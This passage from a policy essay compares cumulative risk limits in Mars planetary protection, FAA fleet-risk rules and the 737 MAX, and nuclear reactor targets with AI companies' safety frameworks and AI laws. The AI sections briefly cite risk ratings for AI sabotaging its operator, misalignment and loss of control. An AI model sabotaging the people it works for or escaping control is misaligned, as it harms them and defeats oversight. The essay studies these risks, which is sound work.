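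The number of near misses reported also depends on how hard each developer looks for them. A careful developer may report 20 a year while a careless one reports two. If a regulator reduced each developer's risk budget for every near miss it reported, the careful developer would lose ten times as much. The regulator would therefore need some way to find the near misses that developers don't report.

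## Has any field set a limit on total risk over a whole programme?

People have set limits on risks they couldn't measure well, and one of those limits was very close to a risk budget. In the 1960s an international committee capped the total chance that any of the world's spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth, and the cap lasted until 1984. Aviation has a limit on risk over a fleet's remaining life, but it covers only one safety problem at a time. Nuclear regulators limit the risk of each reactor but not the total, which depends on how many reactors there are.

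### One chance in a thousand of contaminating Mars

Scientists feared that microbes carried on a spacecraft could multiply and spread on Mars. Nobody could then be sure whether life found there was native, and the microbes might have destroyed any native life. The damage would be permanent, because no later mission could clean the planet. NASA's Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, called the chance to study untouched planets a "once-in-forever opportunity".

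In 1959 NASA told its contractors to sterilise anything that might hit another world. But the Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) explains that nobody can guarantee a large, complicated machine is sterile. Space agencies therefore had to accept some small risk of contamination.

COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, began with limits on each spacecraft. In 1964 it accepted a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that a lander would carry even one living organism, and up to 3 in 100,000 that an unsterilised orbiter or flyby would hit the planet by accident. It also adopted a limit on total risk, which had every part of a risk budget. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) gives this limit as a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 that a planet would be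 contaminated during its "period of biological exploration", the time needed to search it for life. (The National Research Council dates the rule to 1969, and Hall dates it to 1964.)

To divide the total allowed risk among missions, COSPAR needed to know how many there would be. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments on Mars. Steg and Cornell credit them with an estimate of 30 missions for the American lander programme, half the world total. A 1967 study projected 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. COSPAR eventually defined the period in years, from 1968 to 1988.

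These forecasts were far too high. Only a handful of landers reached Mars by 1988, so a limit for each mission based on 60 landers was stricter than the limit on total risk required. Forecasting too few missions would have been worse, because every mission could then have met its own limit while the total risk exceeded 1 in 1,000. Forecasting too few uses is the more likely mistake for a technology whose use is growing quickly.

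COSPAR allotted each spacefaring nation a share of the total risk, which the nation's space agency could divide among its missions. A NASA office divided the US share. Hall says its method generally favoured flybys and orbiters, which could often comply through accurate guidance alone, over landers, which needed expensive decontamination. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, had an allocation of 4.5 in 100,000. Each of the two Viking launches of 1975, which carried landers, had an allocation of 1 in 10,000.

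An equal split of the total allowed risk among Sagan and Coleman's 90 missions would have given each a limit of about 1 in 90,000. Each Viking launch was allowed nine times that, and the two together used a fifth of the total allowed for all countries.

### From a probability to a number of microbes

An engineer can't look at a spacecraft and see whether its chance of contaminating Mars is below 1 in 10,000. COSPAR's approach was usable because a formula converted that chance into things that engineers could work on. In the National Research Council's version, it is

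chance of contamination = N × R × P(survive) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(grow)

N is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction left afterwards. The other terms are the chances that an organism survives the journey, that the spacecraft hits the surface, that the organism escapes from the spacecraft, and that it then multiplies on Mars.

Viking's figures show how the formula works. The landers could have up to 300,000 bacterial spores on their surfaces before sterilisation, which had to reduce the number to about 30. Suppose the spacecraft is certain to land and each spore has a 1-in-10,000 chance of growing on Mars, the figure the US Space Science Board recommended in 1970. If all 30 spores survived the journey and escaped from the lander, the chance of contamination would be up to 0.3 percent, which is 30 times Viking's limit. The engineers would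 therefore have to show that no more than one spore in 30 would do so. Otherwise they would have to sterilise the lander more thoroughly.

The formula adds up the organisms' separate chances. If those chances are right, the union bound guarantees that the sum can't understate the total, but it can greatly overstate it. If Mars is either habitable for all of the microbes or deadly to all of them, 1,000 microbes are hardly more dangerous than one. The Stanford Research Institute pointed out that the difference could be enormous, since a spacecraft might release a thousand to a million organisms.

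Even the spore count was a proxy for the number of microbes on a spacecraft. Technicians counted heat-resistant spores that grew in a laboratory dish within three days, but the National Research Council notes that growing microbes in a laboratory can miss as many as 99 percent of them. The count was still valuable because two technicians could check the same spacecraft and get similar answers. An AI regulator would need a measure that can be checked just as reliably.

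*The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) divided the risk limit much more finely, for a planned Mars mission that never flew. The model was meant to list every conceivable way the mission could contaminate Mars, including rocket exhaust, leaking propellant, shrapnel from explosive bolts and an orbiter smashed by a meteorite. Each item had boxes for its allocated and estimated risk, and the sum had to stay below the mission's limit. The model also had boxes for "other modes" that nobody had identified.

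Chamberlain conceded that the chance of overlooking an important cause could be larger than the whole allowance for the unforeseen. This is the problem of the flawed analysis again, and a longer list of causes can reduce it but not remove it. Chamberlain still thought planners should meet the limit as far as they could, even though no calculation could prove they had.

### Why COSPAR gave up the total

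The last term in the formula, the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, made the cap unworkable. Engineers could count spores and measure how often rockets missed their targets, but they could not test a microbe on Mars. According to the National Research Council, estimates of this chance varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

In 1978 an American committee used the much better information from the Viking landers to set new values for the chance of growth on Mars: below 1 in 10 billion near the surface outside the polar regions, below 1 in 100 million deeper down, and below 1 in 10 million at the ice caps. The committee said it recommended a number only "reluctantly", and did so because without one nobody could work out how clean a spacecraft had to be to meet COSPAR's policy.

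The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* (1992) explains why such numbers were of so little use. It assumed that a microbe had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the journey and escaping onto the surface. With the 1978 estimate of the chance of growth, a single spacecraft could carry 100 billion microbes and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. With the 1970 estimate, it could carry only 100,000. Replacing one committee's guess with the other's therefore changed the allowance a millionfold, far more than tightening the limit tenfold would have.

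The early guesses at least erred on the safe side. As scientists learned more about Mars, they lowered their estimates of the chance that microbes from Earth would grow there, so the mistake led to unnecessary sterilisation rather than a contaminated planet. An AI regulator couldn't count on that, since new information about a more capable model might just as easily raise the estimate of risk.

The division among nations had a different weakness, because the United States couldn't check what the Soviet Union was doing. *Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 paper, argued that no American precautions could reduce the chance of contamination below the level that Soviet missions had already created. It proposed limiting the American contribution to some fraction of the Soviet one. It also urged the United States to press for details of how Soviet engineers had sterilised two spacecraft, Zond 2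 and Venus 3. It concluded that the United States should relax its own rules if the details never came.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Suppose Soviet missions had a 1 percent chance of having contaminated Mars, and American missions would add an independent 0.1 percent. The total would rise from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The American missions would still do 99 percent as much expected harm as they would if the Soviet missions had been perfectly clean. American care would be pointless only if Mars was almost certainly contaminated already. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied to this paper and a companion one in *Contamination of Mars* (1967). They understood both papers as calls to abandon COSPAR's standards.

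The paper was right, though, that a nation keeping to its share cannot be sure the total will stay within the limit unless it can verify what the others do. A worldwide AI budget would have the same problem if some developers or governments refused inspection.

By the mid-1970s the Stanford Research Institute was also criticising NASA's method of dividing the total among missions as ambiguous. In 1982 NASA proposed that COSPAR replace the quantitative policy, and in 1984 COSPAR adopted five categories based on a mission's destination and type. A mission to a world of no biological interest has no requirements. A Mars lander has to meet a cleanliness standard, which since the 1990s has been stricter for landers that will look for living organisms.

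The 1992 task group endorsed the categories and recommended abandoning the probability calculation. It believed that Earth microbes had almost no chance of multiplying on Mars, but still wanted clean spacecraft, because even dead microbes could distort the results of experiments looking for life.

Categories are much easier to apply, since a mission planner can look up the standard instead of estimating the chance of growth. But the National Research Council points out that anyone who sets both a standard of cleanliness and a maximum chance of contamination is still implicitly assuming something about the chance of growth. If a lander carries 300,000 spores and must have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, each spore's combined chance of surviving, escaping and growing has to be below about 1 in 3 billion.

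### The limits that survive today

COSPAR (2026) describes its current policy as a voluntary standard that isn't legally binding. The policy still includes numbers, but they mostly apply to one mission at a time.

The period of biological exploration for Mars is now 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so it starts again with every mission. The National Research Council describes a limit in NASA's 2005 rules that worked this way. A Mars orbiter had to have at least a 95 percent chance of staying in orbit between 20 and 50 years after launch, unless engineers had cleaned it to Viking's pre-sterilisation standard. One orbiter that just met this rule would have a 5 percent chance of hitting the planet in that period. Twenty of them, failing independently, would have a 64 percent chance of at least one crash, and no rule limited the number of orbiters.

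COSPAR has recently put more weight on probability for icy worlds that may have oceans under their ice, such as Jupiter's moon Europa. The period for these worlds is 1,000 years from the beginning of the 21st century. The concern is that a microbe might reach a place warmer than −28°C, COSPAR's lower temperature limit for reproduction by life from Earth. *New COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (Doran et al., 2024) proposed lighter treatment for an orbiter with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing this within 1,000 years. The long fixed period is closer to the old budget, but the threshold applies to each mission separately. Ten missions just under it could together come close to the 1-in-1,000 risk that COSPAR once allowed for all missions to a planet.

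### How the FAA adds up risk across a fleet

Suppose engineers find a faulty part in an airliner that is already in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether to make airlines fix it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the calculation that the agency uses:

fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to an accident × severity

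The expected number of failures depends on the failure rate, the number of aircraft, how much they fly and how many years they have left. Severity is the fraction of people on board who would die, or the number of deaths, depending on which limit the FAA is checking.

A hypothetical airliner part fails once in 10 million flight hours, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills half the people on board. If 1,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day for another 20 years, the part should fail about six times. Multiplying those failures by the chance of an accident and the share of people killed gives a fleet risk of about 0.03. The FAA's guideline for airliners is 0.02 over the fleet's remaining life, so the FAA would normally require a fix. Yet a passenger's risk of dying from the part's failure is only 1 in 2 billion per flight hour. With 500 aircraft instead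 of 1,000, the same part would be within the guideline.

The values below are from the FAA's 2011 handbook.

| What the FAA estimates for one safety problem | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life with no fix, weighted by the share of people killed | 0.02 for airliners, 0.04 for other operations |
| A person's risk of death per flight hour with no fix | 1 in 10 million |
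| Deaths across the fleet before the fix is complete | 3 |
| A person's risk per flight hour before the fix, above which urgent action may be necessary | 1 in 1 million |
| A person's risk per flight hour before the fix, above which the aircraft shouldn't carry airline passengers | 1 in 100,000 |

The first guideline limits cumulative risk, so it becomes stricter for each aircraft as the fleet grows. An AI regulator could do the same for a known flaw in a model by estimating the total harm the flaw would cause across all deployments until people stopped using the model. The flaw might then need fixing even if the risk from each deployment seemed trivial.

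But the FAA's limit applies to each safety problem separately. Fifty unrelated problems, each at the limit of 0.02, would add up to one expected accident that killed everyone on board. The National Academies found no documented rule for when or how to add the risks of different problems on the same type of aircraft. The FAA therefore has no equivalent lifetime limit for the aircraft as a whole.

### The 737 MAX estimate

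On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down, apparently because of faulty sensor data. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover, but the order didn't mention MCAS.

The FAA completed a fleet-risk estimate on 3 December. FlightGlobal reports that it assumed 4,800 aircraft over the life of the programme and that 1 percent of crews would fail to follow the order successfully. According to The Columbian, the FAA estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the system. The crash figure is 770 times the guideline of 0.02.

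The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Rough arithmetic shows how the guidelines allowed the FAA to expect 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime and not ground the aircraft. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the FAA's estimate works out to one crash per 7,800 aircraft-years. A passenger's risk would be about 1 in 23 million per flight hour, which is within the guideline of 1 in 10 million. With about 380 aircraft in service, expected deaths would reach three, the limit for the period before a fix, after nearly four months. The lifetime figure was a strong reason to require a fix, but the short-term figures gave the FAA little reason to ground the aircraft at once.

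On the same assumptions, the chance of another crash in the 14 weeks between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash was about 1 percent. The estimate was probably much too low, though the FAA may instead have been very unlucky.

The 1 percent figure for crews is an obvious possible source of error. If the calculation had assumed that one crew in ten would fail to respond correctly, it would have given about 154 crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had to choose a similar number for a different analysis. The pilots Jones asked gave hugely varying answers, and Jones settled on 1 in 100. The result of such an analysis can be stated to three or four digits even though one of its inputs is little more than a guess.

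Boeing told FlightGlobal that its actions and the FAA's were "fully consistent" with the FAA's analysis and established process. If so, the process was flawed, because the danger was detected when the limit was breached, but no rule required grounding the aircraft if the breach was large enough. According to the National Academies, only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft, and the agency deliberately gives its engineers no numerical threshold for grounding.

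### What the reviewers wanted to change

After the crashes, Congress required an independent review of the FAA's method. The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the reviewers, so the National Academies' 2022 report covers the method in general.

The National Academies' most useful criticism is that the FAA compared only its best estimate with the guideline. Suppose the best estimate is 0.01 but the plausible range runs from 0.001 to 0.1. The estimate is within the limit of 0.02, although the true risk could be five times that limit. The National Academies recommended rules for such cases, and suggested that the FAA could collect more data or rely more on backup systems and safety margins. They also found that the FAA had no documented independent review of these calculations and only one recognised expert in the method.

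The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft replacement for the 2011 version, addresses some of this. It recommends recalculating with high and low values when an important input is uncertain. When the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, it allows one expected death before the fix instead of three. By the rough arithmetic above, the lower limit would have given the FAA less than six weeks after its estimate to get the MAX fixed or stop it flying, and the Ethiopian crash came 14 weeks after the estimate.

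The draft is less cautious in other ways. It tells engineers not to use deliberately pessimistic estimates, because these could divert the FAA's limited resources from more dangerous problems. It also warns them not to set every uncertain input to its worst value at once. This advice is sensible for an agency that ranks many ordinary faults and can correct its mistakes after an accident, but it would be a poor rule for a danger that could be unrecoverable. The draft also says the guidelines don't compel anyone to act.

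### Nuclear limits for each reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. A similar goal covers cancer.

These goals are hard to check directly, so the commission also uses targets for the reactor itself. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. Under international guidance, core damage should be ten times rarer in new reactors than in old ones.

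A target per reactor-year is convenient because an operator can work towards it without knowing how many reactors anyone else will build. Engineers can also estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and they can measure many of those rates. But the total risk grows with the number of reactors. The table assumes that every reactor is exactly at its target and that reactors fail independently.

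| Reactors | Core-damage accidents expected per year | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 95, about the number in the US | 0.0095 | 32% |
| 440, roughly the number in the world | 0.044 | 83% |
| 1,320, all at the target for old reactors | 0.13 | 99.5% |
| 1,320, with the 880 new ones ten times safer | 0.053 | 88% |

Core damage does not always lead to a catastrophe. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, but little radioactive material escaped. If 440 reactors each exactly met the target for large early releases, the chance of at least one such release in 40 years would be about 16 percent.

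If the world tripled its reactors without making them safer (third row), accidents would come about once every eight years instead of once every 23, although every operator would still be meeting the same target. To keep the total risk where it was, each reactor's limit would have to fall to about 1 in 30,000. If the new reactors were ten times safer than the old ones (fourth row), tripling the fleet would raise the yearly risk by only a fifth, and most of the risk would still come from the old reactors.

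The record is worse than the target. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, at least five large reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those years came before the targets existed, and Chernobyl's design would not have met American standards, so the record doesn't show that today's reactors miss the target. A limit on each reactor can also leave out the risk of one event damaging several reactors, as happened at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three.

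The choice of unit matters here, as it did for AI. If a company replaced one large reactor with twelve small ones that each met the same target, the permitted chance of core damage somewhere on the site would be up to twelve times as high for the same amount of electricity. Each accident would probably be smaller, which might justify the change, but a regulator who looked only at the risk per reactor-year wouldn't see the increase.

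The National Academies recommended the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the FAA as a model, mainly because of how it uses risk estimates. The commission considers the calculated risk alongside backup systems, safety margins and compliance with ordinary rules, so a low estimate alone can't justify a reactor. This protects against mistakes in the calculation but doesn't limit the total risk from all reactors, and the American targets don't become stricter when someone builds another one.

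## Do AI companies and laws limit total risk today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies for catastrophic risk, but none of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe for one model or for all models together. No AI law sets one either. AI companies mostly test whether a model has reached a certain level of capability, then judge whether its safeguards are strong enough. The nuclear target sets a number for each reactor, so anyone can estimate the total risk by multiplying it by the number of reactors.

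### What the leading companies promise

OpenAI rates each model's capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself under its *Preparedness Framework*. Before releasing a model rated "high", it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company has strengthened the requirements for meeting this standard, but the standard contains no number. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second framework explaining how it complies with new laws, and says the older one remains the foundation.

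The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews whether releasing it would be safe.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, plus any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

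| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability of catastrophe | None | None | None |
| What the company judges | All its deployed models, every 3–6 months | Each model | Each model |
| Does it add risk across its models? | Yes, but only in words | No | No |
| Does it add risk across years? | No | No | No |
| Does it add risk across companies? | It discusses the industry's risk but sets no limit | No | No |

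### Adding up "low" and "very low"

Anthropic says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are in words, not numbers. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and rated four dangers.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
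| AI helps people make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new kinds of these weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Nobody can add up these ratings without knowing what probabilities the words stand for. If "very low" means a 1-in-10,000 chance and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the four dangers add up to 0.13 percent. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the total is 1.3 percent.

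The policy doesn't define the period each rating covers either. Suppose "low" means a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe over the six months until the next report. Anthropic could then rate the risk "low" in twenty reports in a row, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe over those ten years would be 9.5 percent.

For each danger, Anthropic assesses the risk that the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like its own. The industry's actual risk may be very different. Suppose there are five developers and Anthropic's models carry a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The total would be about 0.5 percent if the other four were like Anthropic, but about 2.1 percent if each of them were five times as risky.

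In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In the same part of the report, Anthropic disclosed a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under a risk budget, Anthropic would have to count the extra risk from those eleven months against its limit, but its verbal ratings don't show how much to count.

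The August report does have a structure that could support a budget. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour in general, and unknown problems that appear only in certain contexts. The risk from each kind is the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards wouldn't prevent. Adding the three products would give a total, but Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum. He would call the overall risk "medium", but the ratings aren't defined, so it's hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree.

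METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to unpublished material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating. The rating may still be right, but the lack of support makes it a poor basis for a budget.

### Two criticisms of the policies

The most detailed comparison of company policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

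One criterion was whether a company defines its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see or challenge it. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious if the company later weakened its standards.

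The scores measure what companies have written down, not how safely they behave. They involve subjective judgment and predate Anthropic's rewrite. But the finding on risk tolerance still holds for the three leading companies, because none has added a number.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more fundamental criticism of AI companies' safety policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, published the essay, but the three speak only for themselves. They reviewed five policies, the newest from early 2025, and found that companies list the dangers they can foresee, test for those, and continue if the tests go well. This makes sense only if the remaining risk is small, and no company estimated that risk.

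They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance of having no adequate safeguard, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. Their best example is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that the policy left out no substantial threat, but the policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic didn't yet understand it well enough.

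Small gaps in detection also add up over many releases. Suppose one new model in five has some dangerous capability, and the tests miss it 10 percent of the time but never raise a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 2.4 percent chance of having the capability anyway. If a company releases ten such models, and the errors are independent, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one has it. (Having the capability is of course not the same as causing a catastrophe.)

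Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute any numbers that companies publish, and they welcome that. Committees that had to supply a number for Mars produced guesses that differed by up to ten orders of magnitude, which suggests some caution. Guesses that poor would be useless as limits, but publishing them would still show where people disagree. The essay suggests that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and governments. That may be true, but companies may also not know what number to give.

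Anthropic has since answered one of the essay's criticisms, that the company had never published a principled argument that its work does more good than harm. In the February report, Anthropic argued that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", but it gave no figures for the costs or benefits.

### How marginal risk can drift upwards

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 organisations with safety policies also refer, explicitly or implicitly, to their competitors' current models as a baseline. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company with such a clause may weaken its own.

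OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival has released a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" rating if a rival had released a similar one. Google DeepMind's policy lets it lower its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

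There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the request does little good. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because a tester can compare two models without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

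But small increases can accumulate. Suppose that all the AI models on the market together create a 1 percent yearly risk of an event that kills thousands of people. Every company follows the same rule, that a release may add at most a tenth to the risk that already exists. The first release raises the total to 1.1 percent and the second to 1.21 percent. After ten releases, the total is

1% × 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6%

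After twenty releases, the yearly risk is 6.7 percent. No company has broken the rule, because each one compared its release with a market that earlier releases had already made more dangerous. If each company had compared its release with the original 1 percent, the second release would have broken the rule. With one release at the start of each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 16 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if the yearly risk had stayed at 1 percent.

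If each release could add only 1 percent, ten releases would raise the total by about 10 percent instead of 160 percent. Williams and colleagues point out that a company can't apply such a clause properly without deciding how large an increase is "meaningful", and OpenAI's clause doesn't include a figure.

Whether a second unprotected model adds little risk also depends on the type of danger. The argument that it does works best for skilled attackers, who will find the weakest model anyway, but fails for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has 90 million. Each million users create a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000 with weak safeguards and 1 in a million with strong ones, so the total is 0.019 percent. If the careful company copies its rival's weak safeguards, the total rises to 0.1 percent, about five times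 as much. An attacker may also be able to do more harm with two models than with either alone, by using each for what it does best.

OpenAI's clause limits the drift because the company promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival that triggered the change. If every developer kept a promise like this, none could become the new weakest, so safeguards wouldn't keep falling at one company after another. However, companies don't publish all their safeguards, so a company that underestimates a rival's protections could drop below them by mistake and give the next company a reason to lower its own.

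Anthropic has attached conditions to its use of the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies heavily on this argument to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. It must also describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to warn the public. It promises to delay its most capable models until it meets a stated standard if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. These are the situations in which delay would hurt Anthropic least. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one rival that can't make that case, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

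GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, assesses this approach in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the laws count

In Europe, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing a code of practice. Under the code, the company sets *risk acceptance criteria*. For each major danger, it defines measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. If they aren't, it must not go ahead with the model.

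The European code therefore adds up different kinds of risk, but only within one model, and each company chooses how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could set limits that differ by a factor of a hundred. A company could also release ten models that are each acceptable, and no one would have to decide whether their combined risk is acceptable.

The main American laws leave even more to the company's discretion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with the European rules and finds that all of them require developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

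| | Harm covered | Distinctive duty | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Mass harm, but also damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment | Decide whether each model's risk is acceptable | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Deaths or damage on a similar scale | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
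| Illinois's SB 315 | Deaths or damage on a similar scale | Hire independent auditors | None |

None of the four adds up the probability of future harm across models, years or companies. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish a yearly summary of the serious safety incidents that developers report. That summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but no number of incidents triggers a limit.

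These laws mostly hold a company to its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million in California for violating its framework, though it's unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promised to keep its yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 could be fined for exceeding that limit, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Independent audits would have the same weakness if auditors checked only whether a company had followed its framework. Illinois requires outside audits, as CSIS notes, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used them.

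Stricter American proposals have failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. New York also removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act before it became law.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for federal rules. OpenAI proposed that a government agency evaluate the most capable models before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the agency couldn't block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. The proposal also doesn't define the "severe risk" that the agency would evaluate models for.

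Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger system that would let the government block or delay dangerous models. Quartz reports that the rules would apply to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if its developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. At least one independent evaluator would review the results.

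Anthropic's June plan would limit risk rather than capability, so a very capable model could pass if its safeguards were good enough. But the government would still judge one model at a time. Suppose it blocked any model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If it approved 50 models just under that limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5 percent.

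A government could cap capability instead, but a cap wouldn't limit the total risk even if capability could be measured perfectly. It might reduce the danger that comes with each step to a stronger model, which Gan calls step hazard. But a company could double its deployments of a permitted model, and so double the hazard from those deployments, without exceeding the cap.

One advantage of basing a limit on capability is that outsiders can check it. Two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get similar results, much like two technicians counting spores on a spacecraft. But nobody has a formula like COSPAR's for converting a test score into a chance of catastrophe.

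## How large should the total limit be?

A regulator who could convert test scores into a chance of catastrophe would still have to decide how high a chance to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three main ways to choose. Regulators can copy limits from other industries, weigh costs against benefits, or look at the risks people already take, such as driving. For dangers that could kill everyone, some scientists have proposed limits so low that they are close to a ban.

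To compare these methods, suppose the catastrophe is AI killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and each limit covers all developers and deployments together. Each limit can be stated as a yearly chance and as a total over 30 years. For small risks, the total is about 30 times the yearly chance. A limit on a one-time risk counts here as the whole 30-year total.

### Copying limits from other industries

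The limit that regulators copy most often, a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given person dies, works badly for extinction. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the limit, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

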